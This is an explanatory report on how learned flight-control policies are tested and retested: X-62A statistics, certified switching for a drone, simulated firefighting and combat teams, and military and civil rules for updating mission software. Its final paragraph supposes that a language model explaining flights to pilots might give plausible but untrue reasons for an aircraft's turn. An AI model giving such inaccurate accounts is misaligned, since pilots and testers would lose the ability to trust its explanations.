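If a single unchanged version had flown all 21 flights without a failure, those flights would support a success rate above 87 per cent per flight. If every flight had used a different version, each version would have one clean flight, which supports a success rate of only 5 per cent. The supported rate lies between these figures because successive versions have much in common. Determining how much earlier evidence still applies would require a record of what changed and which results the changes could have affected. Those effects are difficult to determine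 for a retrained network.

The safety trips stayed the same while the agents changed, so every flight tested the same monitor, and the flights since the late 1990s also count as evidence for it.

The testers have a good argument for changing the software so often. Hefron said that the X-62A let the team learn and improve the software much faster than other aircraft would have. Shield AI's engineers revise the agent between flights instead of waiting for a formal test event, an approach the company calls "fly-fix-fly". Flying the first version 21 times without changes would have given the team better statistics, but about an agent that closed in too aggressively. Remote Agent's developers had to leave faults in their software because they had no time to retest the fixes, whereas the X-62A's trips and safety pilots made it acceptable to fly fixes with much less testing.

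Gray also argues that ACE used dogfighting as a way to start testing learned systems in the air, not as a goal in itself, and he expects the lessons to apply to any task. On that view, the campaign should be judged by what it showed about how to test such systems, and by that standard it succeeded. A version intended for service would still need its own test campaign once it stopped changing.

### Switching where a certificate fails

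The safety trips react to the state of the aircraft, whatever the agent is capable of. A method published in March 2026 instead tests whether the learned policy can be relied on from the present state. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, apply it to a simulated race in which a drone has to overtake an opponent and reach a gate first, without hitting the gate or entering the air that the opponent pushes downwards. The "hierarchical" in the paper's subtitle refers to levels of verification. There is only one learned policy, and a fixed rule decides when it flies:

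| Where the drone is | What flies it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Already ahead, in the target region | Fallback controller | None given |
| In the region covered by the global certificate | Learned policy | Statistical |
| In a region certified during the race | Learned policy | Statistical |
| Anywhere else | Fallback controller | None |

The fallback controller simulates many possible command sequences and combines the best ones, using the learned policy's suggestion as a starting point. When the drone is outside the certified regions, the controller tries to steer it back into one.

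To build the global certificate, the program randomly picks pairs of nearby starting states. It runs the policy from the first state in each pair, applies the same commands from the second, and records how far the two runs drift apart. The largest drift at each step becomes the safety margin for that step. A state is in the certified region if the policy's run from it reaches the target and avoids every hazard even after the program subtracts these margins.

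The number of samples comes from a theorem in scenario optimisation, a branch of statistics that draws conclusions about unseen cases from random ones:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

ε is the accepted chance of an error in a new case, β (unrelated to the β in Guardrails) is the risk that the sample was misleading, and d is the number of quantities to estimate. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives about 158.

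The global certificate leaves out many states from which the policy would succeed. When the drone is outside the certified region, the program draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and runs the policy from 158 random states inside the ball. If any run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude that run's starting state and tries again with new samples. When all 158 runs succeed, it treats the ball as certified.

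An accepted error of 10 per cent is very high for a safety guarantee. Smith and colleagues chose it because a smaller one would have required too many simulations during the race. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent would take about 15,800 samples instead of 158. The program was already too slow for real use. It averaged 126 milliseconds per decision on a powerful desktop computer, but the drone needed one every 100 milliseconds. The fallback controller, which has no guarantee, was active in 38 per cent of the steps.

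The 10 per cent figure also describes states that the verifier drew at random. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it does not bound the error rate for the states the drone reaches in a race. The labyrinth rollouts, which started from random entry conditions, had the same weakness.

The certificate nevertheless worked well as a guide for switching. Over 500 simulated starts, the combined system succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, the fallback controller alone, or conventional controllers with a safety filter. The opponent flew to the gate using a fixed control rule, so the test does not cover an opponent that tries to block the drone.

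The certificate can respond to more kinds of failure than the safety trips can. It covers reaching the target as well as avoiding hazards, so it can withdraw control from a policy that is flying safely but is unlikely to succeed. It is also easy to renew after a change, since the program computes the global margins in less than a second once it has a newly trained policy. Both advantages depend on an accurate simulator. The X-62A's trips use measurements of the real aircraft, so they would have acted on a dangerous manoeuvre even if every simulation had predicted that it was safe.

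## Two simulated aircraft teams of 2026

When a mission involves several aircraft, the system has to divide the work among them as well as choose what to do next. Two preprints from 2026 describe policies trained for such missions, and both report weaknesses in their own systems. In the first, a trained upper-level policy gives orders to firefighting aircraft, but it can fail when the fire starts somewhere new. In the second, each aircraft in a military team uses a trained policy to follow its orders. One version of this system succeeded in more missions than another, but it also had collisions in more missions. All the experiments were simulated, and neither paper reports an independent replication.

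### A coordinator for ten firefighting aircraft

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained their coordinator in a wildfire simulator from the German Aerospace Center. The coordinator commands five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A seaplane carries 1,300 kilograms of water and can fly for seven hours. An electric aircraft carries 360 kilograms and has to recharge within 27 minutes, but it can refill from small ponds. The fire burns in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, and the coordinator issues new orders every 10 minutes for up to 24 hours.

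The coordinator receives 69 numbers that describe the weather, the time, the fire's position and spread, its distance from towns and water, and the position of each aircraft. They also identify the place where the fire is burning, but they do not include how much water or fuel each aircraft has left.

Each order specifies what to protect, how to follow the target, and how to drop the water. Each aircraft has 17 valid orders, so the whole fleet has about 2 trillion possible combinations at each decision. A hand-written controller on each aircraft then picks the exact target, flies there, and returns for water and fuel when necessary. Only the upper level is learned, whereas Selmonaj and colleagues trained both their commander and the policies below it.

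The coordinator learns with PPO, the algorithm used in the labyrinth, and its reward is the change in this score:

score = 1 − ¼ (area + cost + emissions + deaths) − escape

The four terms in brackets are fractions of the worst possible damage in that place. The last term is 1 if the fire leaves the area and 0 otherwise. A fire still burning inside the area after 24 hours does not count as an escape. Averaged over many fires, the score equals the share of fires that stayed inside the area minus the average damage. A coordinator that kept 98.1 per cent of fires inside and scored 0.972 therefore had average damage of only 0.009. This means the score depends mostly on whether fires escape.

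### Training in one place or two

The researchers trained one coordinator on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California, and another on fires around a small town in the Pyrenees. A third trained in both places at once. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires in total. The researchers then tested all three on the same 1,000 new fires in each place. They also tested them on Salamis, a Greek island where none had trained.

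The baselines were random orders and a fixed rule that sends the seaplanes to protect towns and the electric aircraft to protect water sources. The table gives the average scores.

| Who gives the orders | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator trained in Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Coordinator trained in the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Coordinator trained in both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
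| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random orders | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained in Palisades did well there but was no better than random orders in the Pyrenees. In both of the other places it scored below the fixed rule, which involves no learning. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees lost much less when used elsewhere. The paper at one point calls its shortfall of 0.029 in Palisades statistically insignificant, but the 95 per cent interval in the paper's table is 0.013 to 0.045, which excludes zero, so the loss is probably real.

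Training in both places did not measurably reduce peak performance. Based on the confidence intervals, a loss of more than about 0.01 in Palisades or 0.02 in the Pyrenees is unlikely. The order of training mattered, however. When the researchers used half the training budget in Palisades and then the other half in the Pyrenees, the coordinator scored worse in each place than one trained only there. They suggest that it partly forgot what it had learned first.

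### Why a training score says little about the mission

A training score depends partly on how hard the training scenario is. In Palisades, random orders kept 87.9 per cent of fires inside the area. In the Pyrenees, the coordinator trained there kept only 15.5 per cent inside, about twice the fixed rule's 7.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the low figure to a fleet too small for the fires. Comparing the coordinators only on the scenarios they were trained in would favour the Palisades one, which scored 0.972 against 0.017, although it does worse in unfamiliar places.

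It also depends on how closely the policy fits the particular fires it was trained on. The researchers trained another coordinator on Pyrenees fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on fires starting there but −0.069 when the starting point varied within a 4-square-kilometre region. If that region is square, no fire started more than about 1.4 kilometres from the training point. The coordinator trained on varied fires also did well at the fixed point, although it had never trained on that specific fire.

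This result undermines a claim from the group's previous work. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2025) reported that the trained coordinator beat the baseline "regardless of mission uncertainties". That study used two aircraft in one location and took its scores from the training runs. Wind and other conditions varied between runs, but the fire always started at the same point, so the study could not show what would happen if the fire started elsewhere.

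Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the Palisades coordinator transferred badly because an easy scenario puts little pressure on it to learn good tactics. This is plausible, but the two places also differ in terrain, wind and fire detection time, so comparing only these two cannot isolate the effect of difficulty.

The coordinator's inputs are another possible explanation. Many are map coordinates, and the same coordinates correspond to different terrain in each place. The input that identifies the Pyrenees would also have been zero throughout training in Palisades, so the network's weights for that input would have stayed at their arbitrary starting values. In the Pyrenees, that input switches on and these untrained weights affect the network's output. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees had the same problem in Palisades but still worked, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.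 Retraining without the place identifier would show how much it matters.

### How far the unseen tests reach

The paper does not explain why the researchers chose Salamis, and it still lists testing on unseen scenarios as future work. Salamis turned out to be harder than Palisades and easier than the Pyrenees, so it did not test the coordinators in a place harder than the hardest one used in training.

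A thousand fires on one island give a precise estimate for that island but provide little information about how results vary between places. By the formula for failure-free runs, showing that the coordinator beats the fixed rule in at least 90 per cent of places would require tests in 29 randomly chosen places, with the coordinator winning in every one.

The researchers also tested the policies, without retraining them, in weather that was 5 degrees hotter, with humidity 10 percentage points lower and 20 per cent more wind. In Palisades, the score of the coordinator trained in both places fell from 0.973 to 0.380, much as the delivery drone's success rate fell in strong wind. It still did better than the fixed rule, which scored 0.148. In mild weather every policy, including random orders, scored at least 0.995, so testing only in mild weather would have shown no benefit from training.

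The paper describes only one training run for each coordinator, so its confidence intervals account for differences between fires but not for chance differences between training runs. Those chance differences had a large effect in one of the labyrinth's rooms, and they could explain some of the differences between the firefighting coordinators. In the simulator, the coordinator also has perfect information, and the aircraft always follow its orders.

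### The aircraft teams in GURU

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that the software company MSBAI has built to automate engineering and operations. Learned models may propose actions, but fixed rules and validated physics determine which are safe. One application is a simulated conflict between a Blue and a Red team of aircraft. The researchers work for MSBAI and the software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

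The design divides the work by how far ahead each part plans. A planning layer chooses a course for the team, such as flanking the opponent on the left or encircling it. A faster layer turns that course into movements over the next few moments. Symbolic checks, which are explicit rules written by people, reject a course if too few aircraft are active or communications are too poor. They also enforce a minimum duration for each course and switch to a fallback if no normal course is allowed.

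In the prototype, each aircraft runs a copy of the same learned policy, a neural network that receives the aircraft's own observations, messages from the others, its goal and the assigned course. No learned upper level chooses the course.

The faster layer can also use model-predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the aircraft to predict where different sequences of commands would lead over a short period. It carries out only the first command of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state. GURU's version samples many random sequences and scores each on distance from the goal, control use, closeness to other aircraft and several other factors. In the prototype, this controller flies some of the opponents in training and serves as a baseline for the learned policy.

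### More successes and more collisions

A mission succeeds if at least half of the Blue aircraft reach the objective. Grosvenor and colleagues first tested the learned policy at three points in training, on 256 simulated worlds it had not trained on. The success rate rose from 0 to 0.8 per cent and then to 48.4 per cent. On a second set of worlds, the final version succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time.

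They then compared two versions from a separate training process with several stages, called I1 and I2:

| Measure | I1 | I2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds where the mission succeeded | 0.561 | 0.695 |
| Average share of the objective achieved | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Share of Blue aircraft that survived | 0.740 | 0.762 |
| Share of worlds with a collision | 0.021 | 0.039 |

In every 1,000 missions, I2 would succeed in 134 more but have a collision in 18 more. Over ten missions, the chance of at least one collision would rise from about 19 to 33 per cent. The paper does not give the number of worlds in this comparison. If it was 256 for each of the four random seeds, a difference in collisions this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 100.

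Measuring safety by survival alone would have hidden this problem and made I2 look safer, because more Blue aircraft survived under it. Grosvenor and colleagues reported collisions separately and say that their results do not show an unconditional improvement in safety.

The simulated teams of 200 aircraft mentioned in the paper's abstract come from a test of computing speed that lasted 40 simulation steps. The test does not show that teams of 200 can complete a mission without colliding.

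### Separation as a cost

Grosvenor and colleagues explain that collisions could increase because the model-predictive controller treats separation as a cost and not as a verified constraint. A cost can be traded against other goals. Suppose a controller minimises

cost = seconds to the goal + w × (metres inside the minimum separation)²

A safe path takes 20 seconds, while a shortcut takes 12 seconds but passes 4 metres inside the minimum separation. If w is 0.25, the penalty adds 4 to the shortcut's time, for a total of 16, and the controller takes the shortcut. If w is 1, the total is 28 and the controller takes the safe path. Even then, it would accept the same violation to save more than 16 seconds, whereas a constraint would rule out the shortcut no matter how much time it saved.

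The symbolic checks could not prevent this because they cover which courses are allowed, not how close the aircraft come to each other, so a team could follow every rule and still collide.

The explanation is reasonable, but no experiment in the paper tests it. If the learned policy chose the movements itself, the model-predictive controller's cost terms would not apply directly to those aircraft, and the balance between speed and safety would depend on the rewards used to train the policy. Rerunning I1 and I2 with separation enforced would show how many collisions this prevents and how many missions fail because of it.

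A penalty can still keep collisions rare. Studt and Schildbach (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control*, simulated two predators chasing three prey around obstacles. A learned policy chose a point near one of the prey, and a model-predictive controller steered towards it. The controller could violate the minimum separation, but the penalty grew with the fourth power of the violation. The predators had 6 collisions in 1,000 runs, compared with 986 for a learned policy that controlled acceleration directly. However, a low collision rate achieved this way applies only to the version tested. In GURU, the rate nearly doubled from one version to the next.

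### Separation as a constraint

As a remedy, Grosvenor and colleagues propose making separation a hard constraint and checking it independently of the controller. They have not yet tested this in the aircraft simulation.

A hard constraint can leave the controller with no permitted action. If a gust pushes two aircraft closer than the minimum separation, the limit is already violated whatever the controller commands. Studt and Schildbach made their separation limits soft for this reason. A system with hard limits needs a fallback for such cases, as does a satellite's shield when every choice is too risky.

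The check also has to predict what the other aircraft will do. GURU's controller currently assumes that its neighbours keep a constant velocity. If a neighbour turns with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, it will be 40 metres from its predicted position after two seconds. A path that satisfied the constraint when the controller chose it, with a predicted gap of 30 metres, could then end in a collision. To guarantee separation, either the check must allow for every manoeuvre the neighbour could make, or the neighbour must follow an agreed path.

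*Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) warns that the sampling method GURU uses can produce unsafe paths when several agents share a space. *CoRL-MPPI* (2025) addresses this by shifting the distribution from which the controller samples its commands. The shift makes commands that satisfy the collision-avoidance limits as likely as possible while staying close to the original distribution, so the controller does not have to rely only on a penalty after sampling. An independent check of the chosen command would still be useful, because a sample can fall outside the limits.

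### New conditions and missing requirements

Testing in new places exposed the firefighting coordinator's weakness, but it would not have exposed GURU's collisions if the testers had counted only successful missions. GURU's test worlds were also new to its policy, and its success rate in them went up. The testers found the collisions because they also measured something that the definition of success left out.

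The firefighting study has a similar gap. Its score does not include collisions between aircraft, although ten may be working on the same fire. It also gives very little weight to deaths, because it divides them by the largest possible death toll, which is 300,000 in Palisades. One hundred deaths there would lower the score by 0.00008. In Palisades, the scores of the coordinator trained only there and the one trained in both places differ by 0.001. This is well within the range of chance, but a difference that small could correspond to 1,200 deaths per fire.

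The paper does not report any such difference, and it describes the score as notional. But the score would also give more weight to saving people in some places than in others. The maximum in the Pyrenees is 10,000, so one death there lowers the score 30 times as much as one in Palisades. Training in more places would not correct this. A fire service would have to decide how much each kind of loss should count, and set a separate limit for any loss it would not accept in exchange for a smaller fire.

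## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the rules for accepting mission software

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly in teams with crewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It eventually wants about 1,000 of them, for strikes, reconnaissance, electronic warfare and use as decoys. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that it awarded the first production contracts in June 2026, for General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. The prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

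Software decides how each aircraft carries out a human's orders. The Air Force wants to update this software often, possibly between one day's flight and the next. Whether that is practical depends on how much testing the Air Force must repeat after each update.

### Mission software sold separately

The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately, so it wrote a standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), to make them work together. The U.S. Air Force's slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) divide the software into two parts. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, which handles basic flying. A mission autonomy provider, which may be a different company, supplies the software for tactics and other mission-level functions. Any mission software that follows A-GRA should be able to connect to any aircraft that follows it.

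A human still assigns the mission. In combat, that person will usually be the pilot of a nearby fighter. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* describes the orders as "intent-based", which lets one person manage several aircraft. For example, a pilot might order two of them to guard a stretch of airspace. The mission software would choose their positions and decide when to turn towards an intruder, and the flight software would move the control surfaces.

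Six companies can compete to supply the mission software over six years. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are taking part in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027. Pairing the three companies' software with two types of aircraft already gives six combinations to test. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said in *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, that the company's software has to work on both aircraft in simulation, but there was only time to flight-test it on one.

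### The flights of 2026

In February 2026, General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A with Sidekick, Collins's mission software. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that a person at a ground console switched on the autonomy and sent mission-level commands for more than four hours. General Atomics said the aircraft followed the commands accurately.

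The flight is good evidence that the two companies' software can work together, but it provides little information about reliability. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this chance to 5 per cent for four hours gives

e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = 0.75 per hour

Even if nothing went wrong, the flight shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the software fails no more than once every 80 minutes on average.

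Later that month, the YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Shield AI's program, Hivemind, completed a series of tests, and then Anduril's own program, Lattice, took over and repeated them. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Hivemind tests included responding to mission changes and performing some initial behaviours.

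Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, an official guide to the standard, claims that developers can move mission software between aircraft in hours instead of months. Bradley said that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. The two estimates may describe different amounts of work, and it is unclear how much testing either includes.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the unit that is working out how to use the aircraft. He compared the early tests to those for a student pilot, who must show they can fly, stay in assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before attempting anything harder. In July, his unit flew the aircraft alongside crewed ones in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's operational test centre observed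 the exercise under a new process meant to provide data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual.

The autumn tests involved more of the mission. An F-22 pilot in the air gave orders to a YFQ-44A running Hivemind. On 26 October, Hivemind flew several aircraft in formation and had them practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the results in November. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes that the company did not specify how many aircraft took part or which types. Without those details, we cannot calculate a success rate or know whether aircraft from both manufacturers flew together.

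In December, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise with a larger force of crewed aircraft. An officer from Jensen's unit had said in September that CCA had not yet taken part in a real exercise of that size, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. An exercise like this could expose problems that a test with one fighter would miss, such as conflicting orders from several pilots.

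### How much of the software is learned

Neither Collins nor Shield AI appears to have disclosed how it built the software it flies on CCA. The magazine calls the programs "AI pilots" that learn to carry out missions, but that description does not show that either company used reinforcement learning.

Shield AI trained reinforcement learning agents for the X-62A, and General Atomics flew its own reinforcement learning software on an Avenger drone in December 2022 (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023). Learned components in CCA are therefore plausible, but a company may use different methods in a research flight than in a product it has to support for years.

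It is also unclear whether the mission software is itself hierarchical. Shield AI (2026) says its work for the programme involves developing "behaviors" for several aircraft operating together. A behaviour could be a learned subtask policy, a hand-written routine, or a name for something the whole program can do. The division between mission and flight autonomy is a software hierarchy, but it would exist even if programmers had written all the code by hand.

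Public evidence does not show that any of the six companies uses learned subtask policies for CCA, so retesting such policies is a hypothetical problem. If any company does use them, the Air Force will need a solution.

### Military rules

Both types of aircraft have launched air-to-air missiles in tests. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the rules for weapons of this kind. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

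The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases. The same aircraft could fall into either category, depending on whether the pilot selects each target or only orders the aircraft to defend an area.

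Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Developers of a learned hierarchy must therefore test the upper level as well as the subtask policies, because a perfectly flown attack outside the intended area would still violate the requirement.

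After initial operational testing, any change to the system requires new verification and testing to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Developers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. They must also identify new operating states and test each new or revised one. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a system's operating state and require new testing.

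The directive applies to any development method, including reinforcement learning. It does not ban learning after release, but a weapon that kept learning in service would repeatedly trigger the requirement for new tests. Developers would probably have to collect flight data, retrain the policy on the ground and test the new version before using it.

The idea of an operating state applies less clearly to a neural network. Conventional software may have named modes, such as "search" and "attack", with written conditions for moving between them. A retrained network can keep the same modes and still act differently in thousands of situations. On a narrow reading of the term, the developer has added no new state and only needs to recheck the critical safety features, but on a broad reading the whole attack mode has changed and needs testing again.

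The department has also issued more specific guidance on testing. Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a February 2025 guidebook covers testing of AI-enabled systems during development. Both call for testing to continue as a system changes. However, the guidebook is only advice, and a general call for continued testing does not determine how many tests a developer should repeat after retraining one policy.

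In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's independent office for overseeing operational testing cut to 46 people. More frequent software updates would give the smaller office more test plans and results to review.

### Civil rules

European civil aviation rules do not apply to military aircraft, but the civil regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has worked out in some detail what developers must show about a learned system. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. It applies to systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. EASA left reinforcement learning, and systems that continue to learn after release, for later guidance.

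In November 2025, EASA moved from guidance towards rules by proposing detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07. The proposal also concentrated on supervised and unsupervised learning, with models that do not change once in use. EASA could still revise it after consultation.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They were still drafting it in 2025, and the drafts limited the first edition to supervised learning completed before a system is released.

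These documents would not cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even if its developers froze it before release. An assessor would still need a way to judge the training. In supervised learning, an assessor can check whether a set of runway photographs includes enough rain, snow and darkness. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own training data by acting in a simulator, so the assessor would have to judge whether the simulator and the reward match the real task, and whether the policy practised in enough of the situations that matter.

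Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, developers can limit retesting of conventional software with a change impact analysis, which traces a change to the requirements, code and tests it affects. If a programmer corrects a fuel calculation, they can use the analysis to find the functions that use the result. This is much harder with a retrained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

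### If one subtask policy changes

Suppose an aircraft's mission software has a learned upper level and four subtask policies, for flying in formation, searching, intercepting and returning to base. The developers retrain the intercept policy so that the aircraft reaches its target sooner, and leave the other networks and the flight software unchanged.

| Earlier evidence | What to do after the change |
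|---|---|
| Tests of the flight software | Keep, if they cover every command that the new policy can send |
| Tests of the intercept policy | Repeat in full |
| Tests of the return policy | Keep, but add tests from any new states in which an intercept can end |
| Tests of the upper level | Repeat wherever an intercept is one of the choices |
| Tests of the whole mission | Run a new sample |
| Exercises with human pilots | Check that pilots can still predict what the aircraft will do |

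The third row is easy to overlook. Suppose the old policy always finished with at least 30 per cent of its fuel, and the testers started every test of the return policy from 30 per cent or more. The new policy flies faster and sometimes finishes with 22 per cent. The new policy and the return policy may each pass all their existing tests, but the aircraft might still run out of fuel on the way home.

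A-GRA would not necessarily reveal this problem. It separates mission software from flight software, but the handover from intercepting to returning happens entirely within the mission software, so every command could be in the correct format and within the aircraft's limits despite the problem. To limit retesting, developers would also need entry and exit conditions between the subtasks, as in the labyrinth. If they required every intercept to end with at least 30 per cent of the fuel left, they could reject the new policy or retrain it before testing a whole mission. Even then, the old tests of the return policy would stay valid only if those tests had established a minimum success rate from every permitted starting state, not just an average.

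The table also depends on the four policies being separate networks. If they share layers, retraining one can change the others, so the developers would have to retest all four. Separate networks may therefore save testing time even if they take longer to train.

The upper level needs new tests even though nobody has changed it. Through experience with the slower policy, it learned when to order an intercept, as the selector in PHANG-MAN did with its subtask policies. It may now fail to order intercepts that the new policy could complete, or order them when the aircraft has too little fuel for the faster approach.

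### The case for updating quickly

The Air Force argues that separating the two kinds of software makes frequent updates safe. Its *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* (2026) claims that developers can update mission software "without impacting airworthiness" and instantly swap in better products. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, wants the programme to respond to its operators every day. Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

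Slow updates have costs of their own. An aircraft may keep a known fault for months, and an enemy may learn to exploit it.

Competition is another reason. In February, the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice for the first group of CCA, but by June Anduril was one of three companies chosen to start work on the software. Companies will receive their full licence fee only if they provide a combat capability that meets users' needs. If every change required months of testing, the Air Force would find it harder to replace a poor product, and companies would have less reason to respond to complaints.

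Developers of other systems have also argued for limiting retests. *Assured Armaments Reference Architecture (AARA)* (2025) claims that clearly defined interfaces reduce regression testing for US Army weapons. ASTM, a standards organisation, describes its standard for run-time assurance as a way to upgrade part of an aircraft's system without recertifying the whole system. Both arguments support keeping evidence about unchanged parts, but they do not show that the mission will still succeed when a learned part behaves differently.

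The argument about airworthiness is strong, but it covers only flight safety. If the flight software rejects dangerous commands whatever their source, a bad update to the mission software should not make the aircraft break up or lose control. An armed aircraft can also do harm by attacking the wrong target while flying perfectly. AIAA (2025), a paper on autonomous aerospace systems, addresses the distinction between mission-critical and safety-critical functions. For CCA, the software that interprets an order to attack is both.

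### The case for more retesting

Aerospace America's *Scaling Autonomy Build Faster Learn Together* states the main worry about rapid updates: "We can now generate software faster than we can believe it." The article is about developers who use generative AI to write code, tests and documents, not AI that flies aircraft. But its argument that confidence has to keep pace with production also applies to retrained policies, because a company that can train a new policy in an afternoon may still need much longer to find out what has changed.

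The article does not call for repeating every test after every update. The best argument for doing so is that a change is difficult to trace through a learned hierarchy. If developers cannot show which earlier results still apply, they have to guess which tests to repeat, and they are most likely to guess wrong about interactions they did not anticipate.

Full retesting would require a large but not impossible amount of computing. Suppose a mission lasts one hour and the developers have 10 hours overnight. By the formula for failure-free runs, these are the resources they would need:

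| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean missions needed | Test rigs running in real time | Computers running 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of at least 95% | 59 | 6 | 1 |
| Success rate of at least 99% | 299 | 30 | 1 |
| Success rate of at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 | 3 |

These figures are for one mission type on one aircraft type. Testing ten mission types on both aircraft would require 20 times as many runs. Teams that mix aircraft running the old and new software would need further tests, because each version may have trained with teammates that behaved like itself.

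If fast simulation were reliable enough, the developers could therefore repeat all the tests overnight on 60 computers, even for the strictest claim in the table, though they would also need time to examine and correct any failures. The case for running only a few tests is stronger on realistic hardware, where repeating them all overnight would take 6,000 rigs. Developers could run every test in fast simulation and use the hardware to test the retrained policy and its handovers.

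They cannot use the same methods to speed up tests that involve people. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the US Air Force Warfare Center, expects the Air Force to learn over time how software changes affect the aircraft and the pilot directing it. A pilot who knows that the aircraft turned away from an intercept at a certain distance under the old software may plan around this. If the aircraft keeps going under the new version, the pilot may be surprised, even though the new version performs better in simulation.

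Jensen would like pilots to discuss each flight with a large language model that could explain what the mission software did and why. This might help them learn about an update quickly, but the language model is also a learned system, and it might give a plausible reason for a turn that was not the real cause. Testers would have to check its explanations against recorded flights, and again after the policies it describes are retrained.
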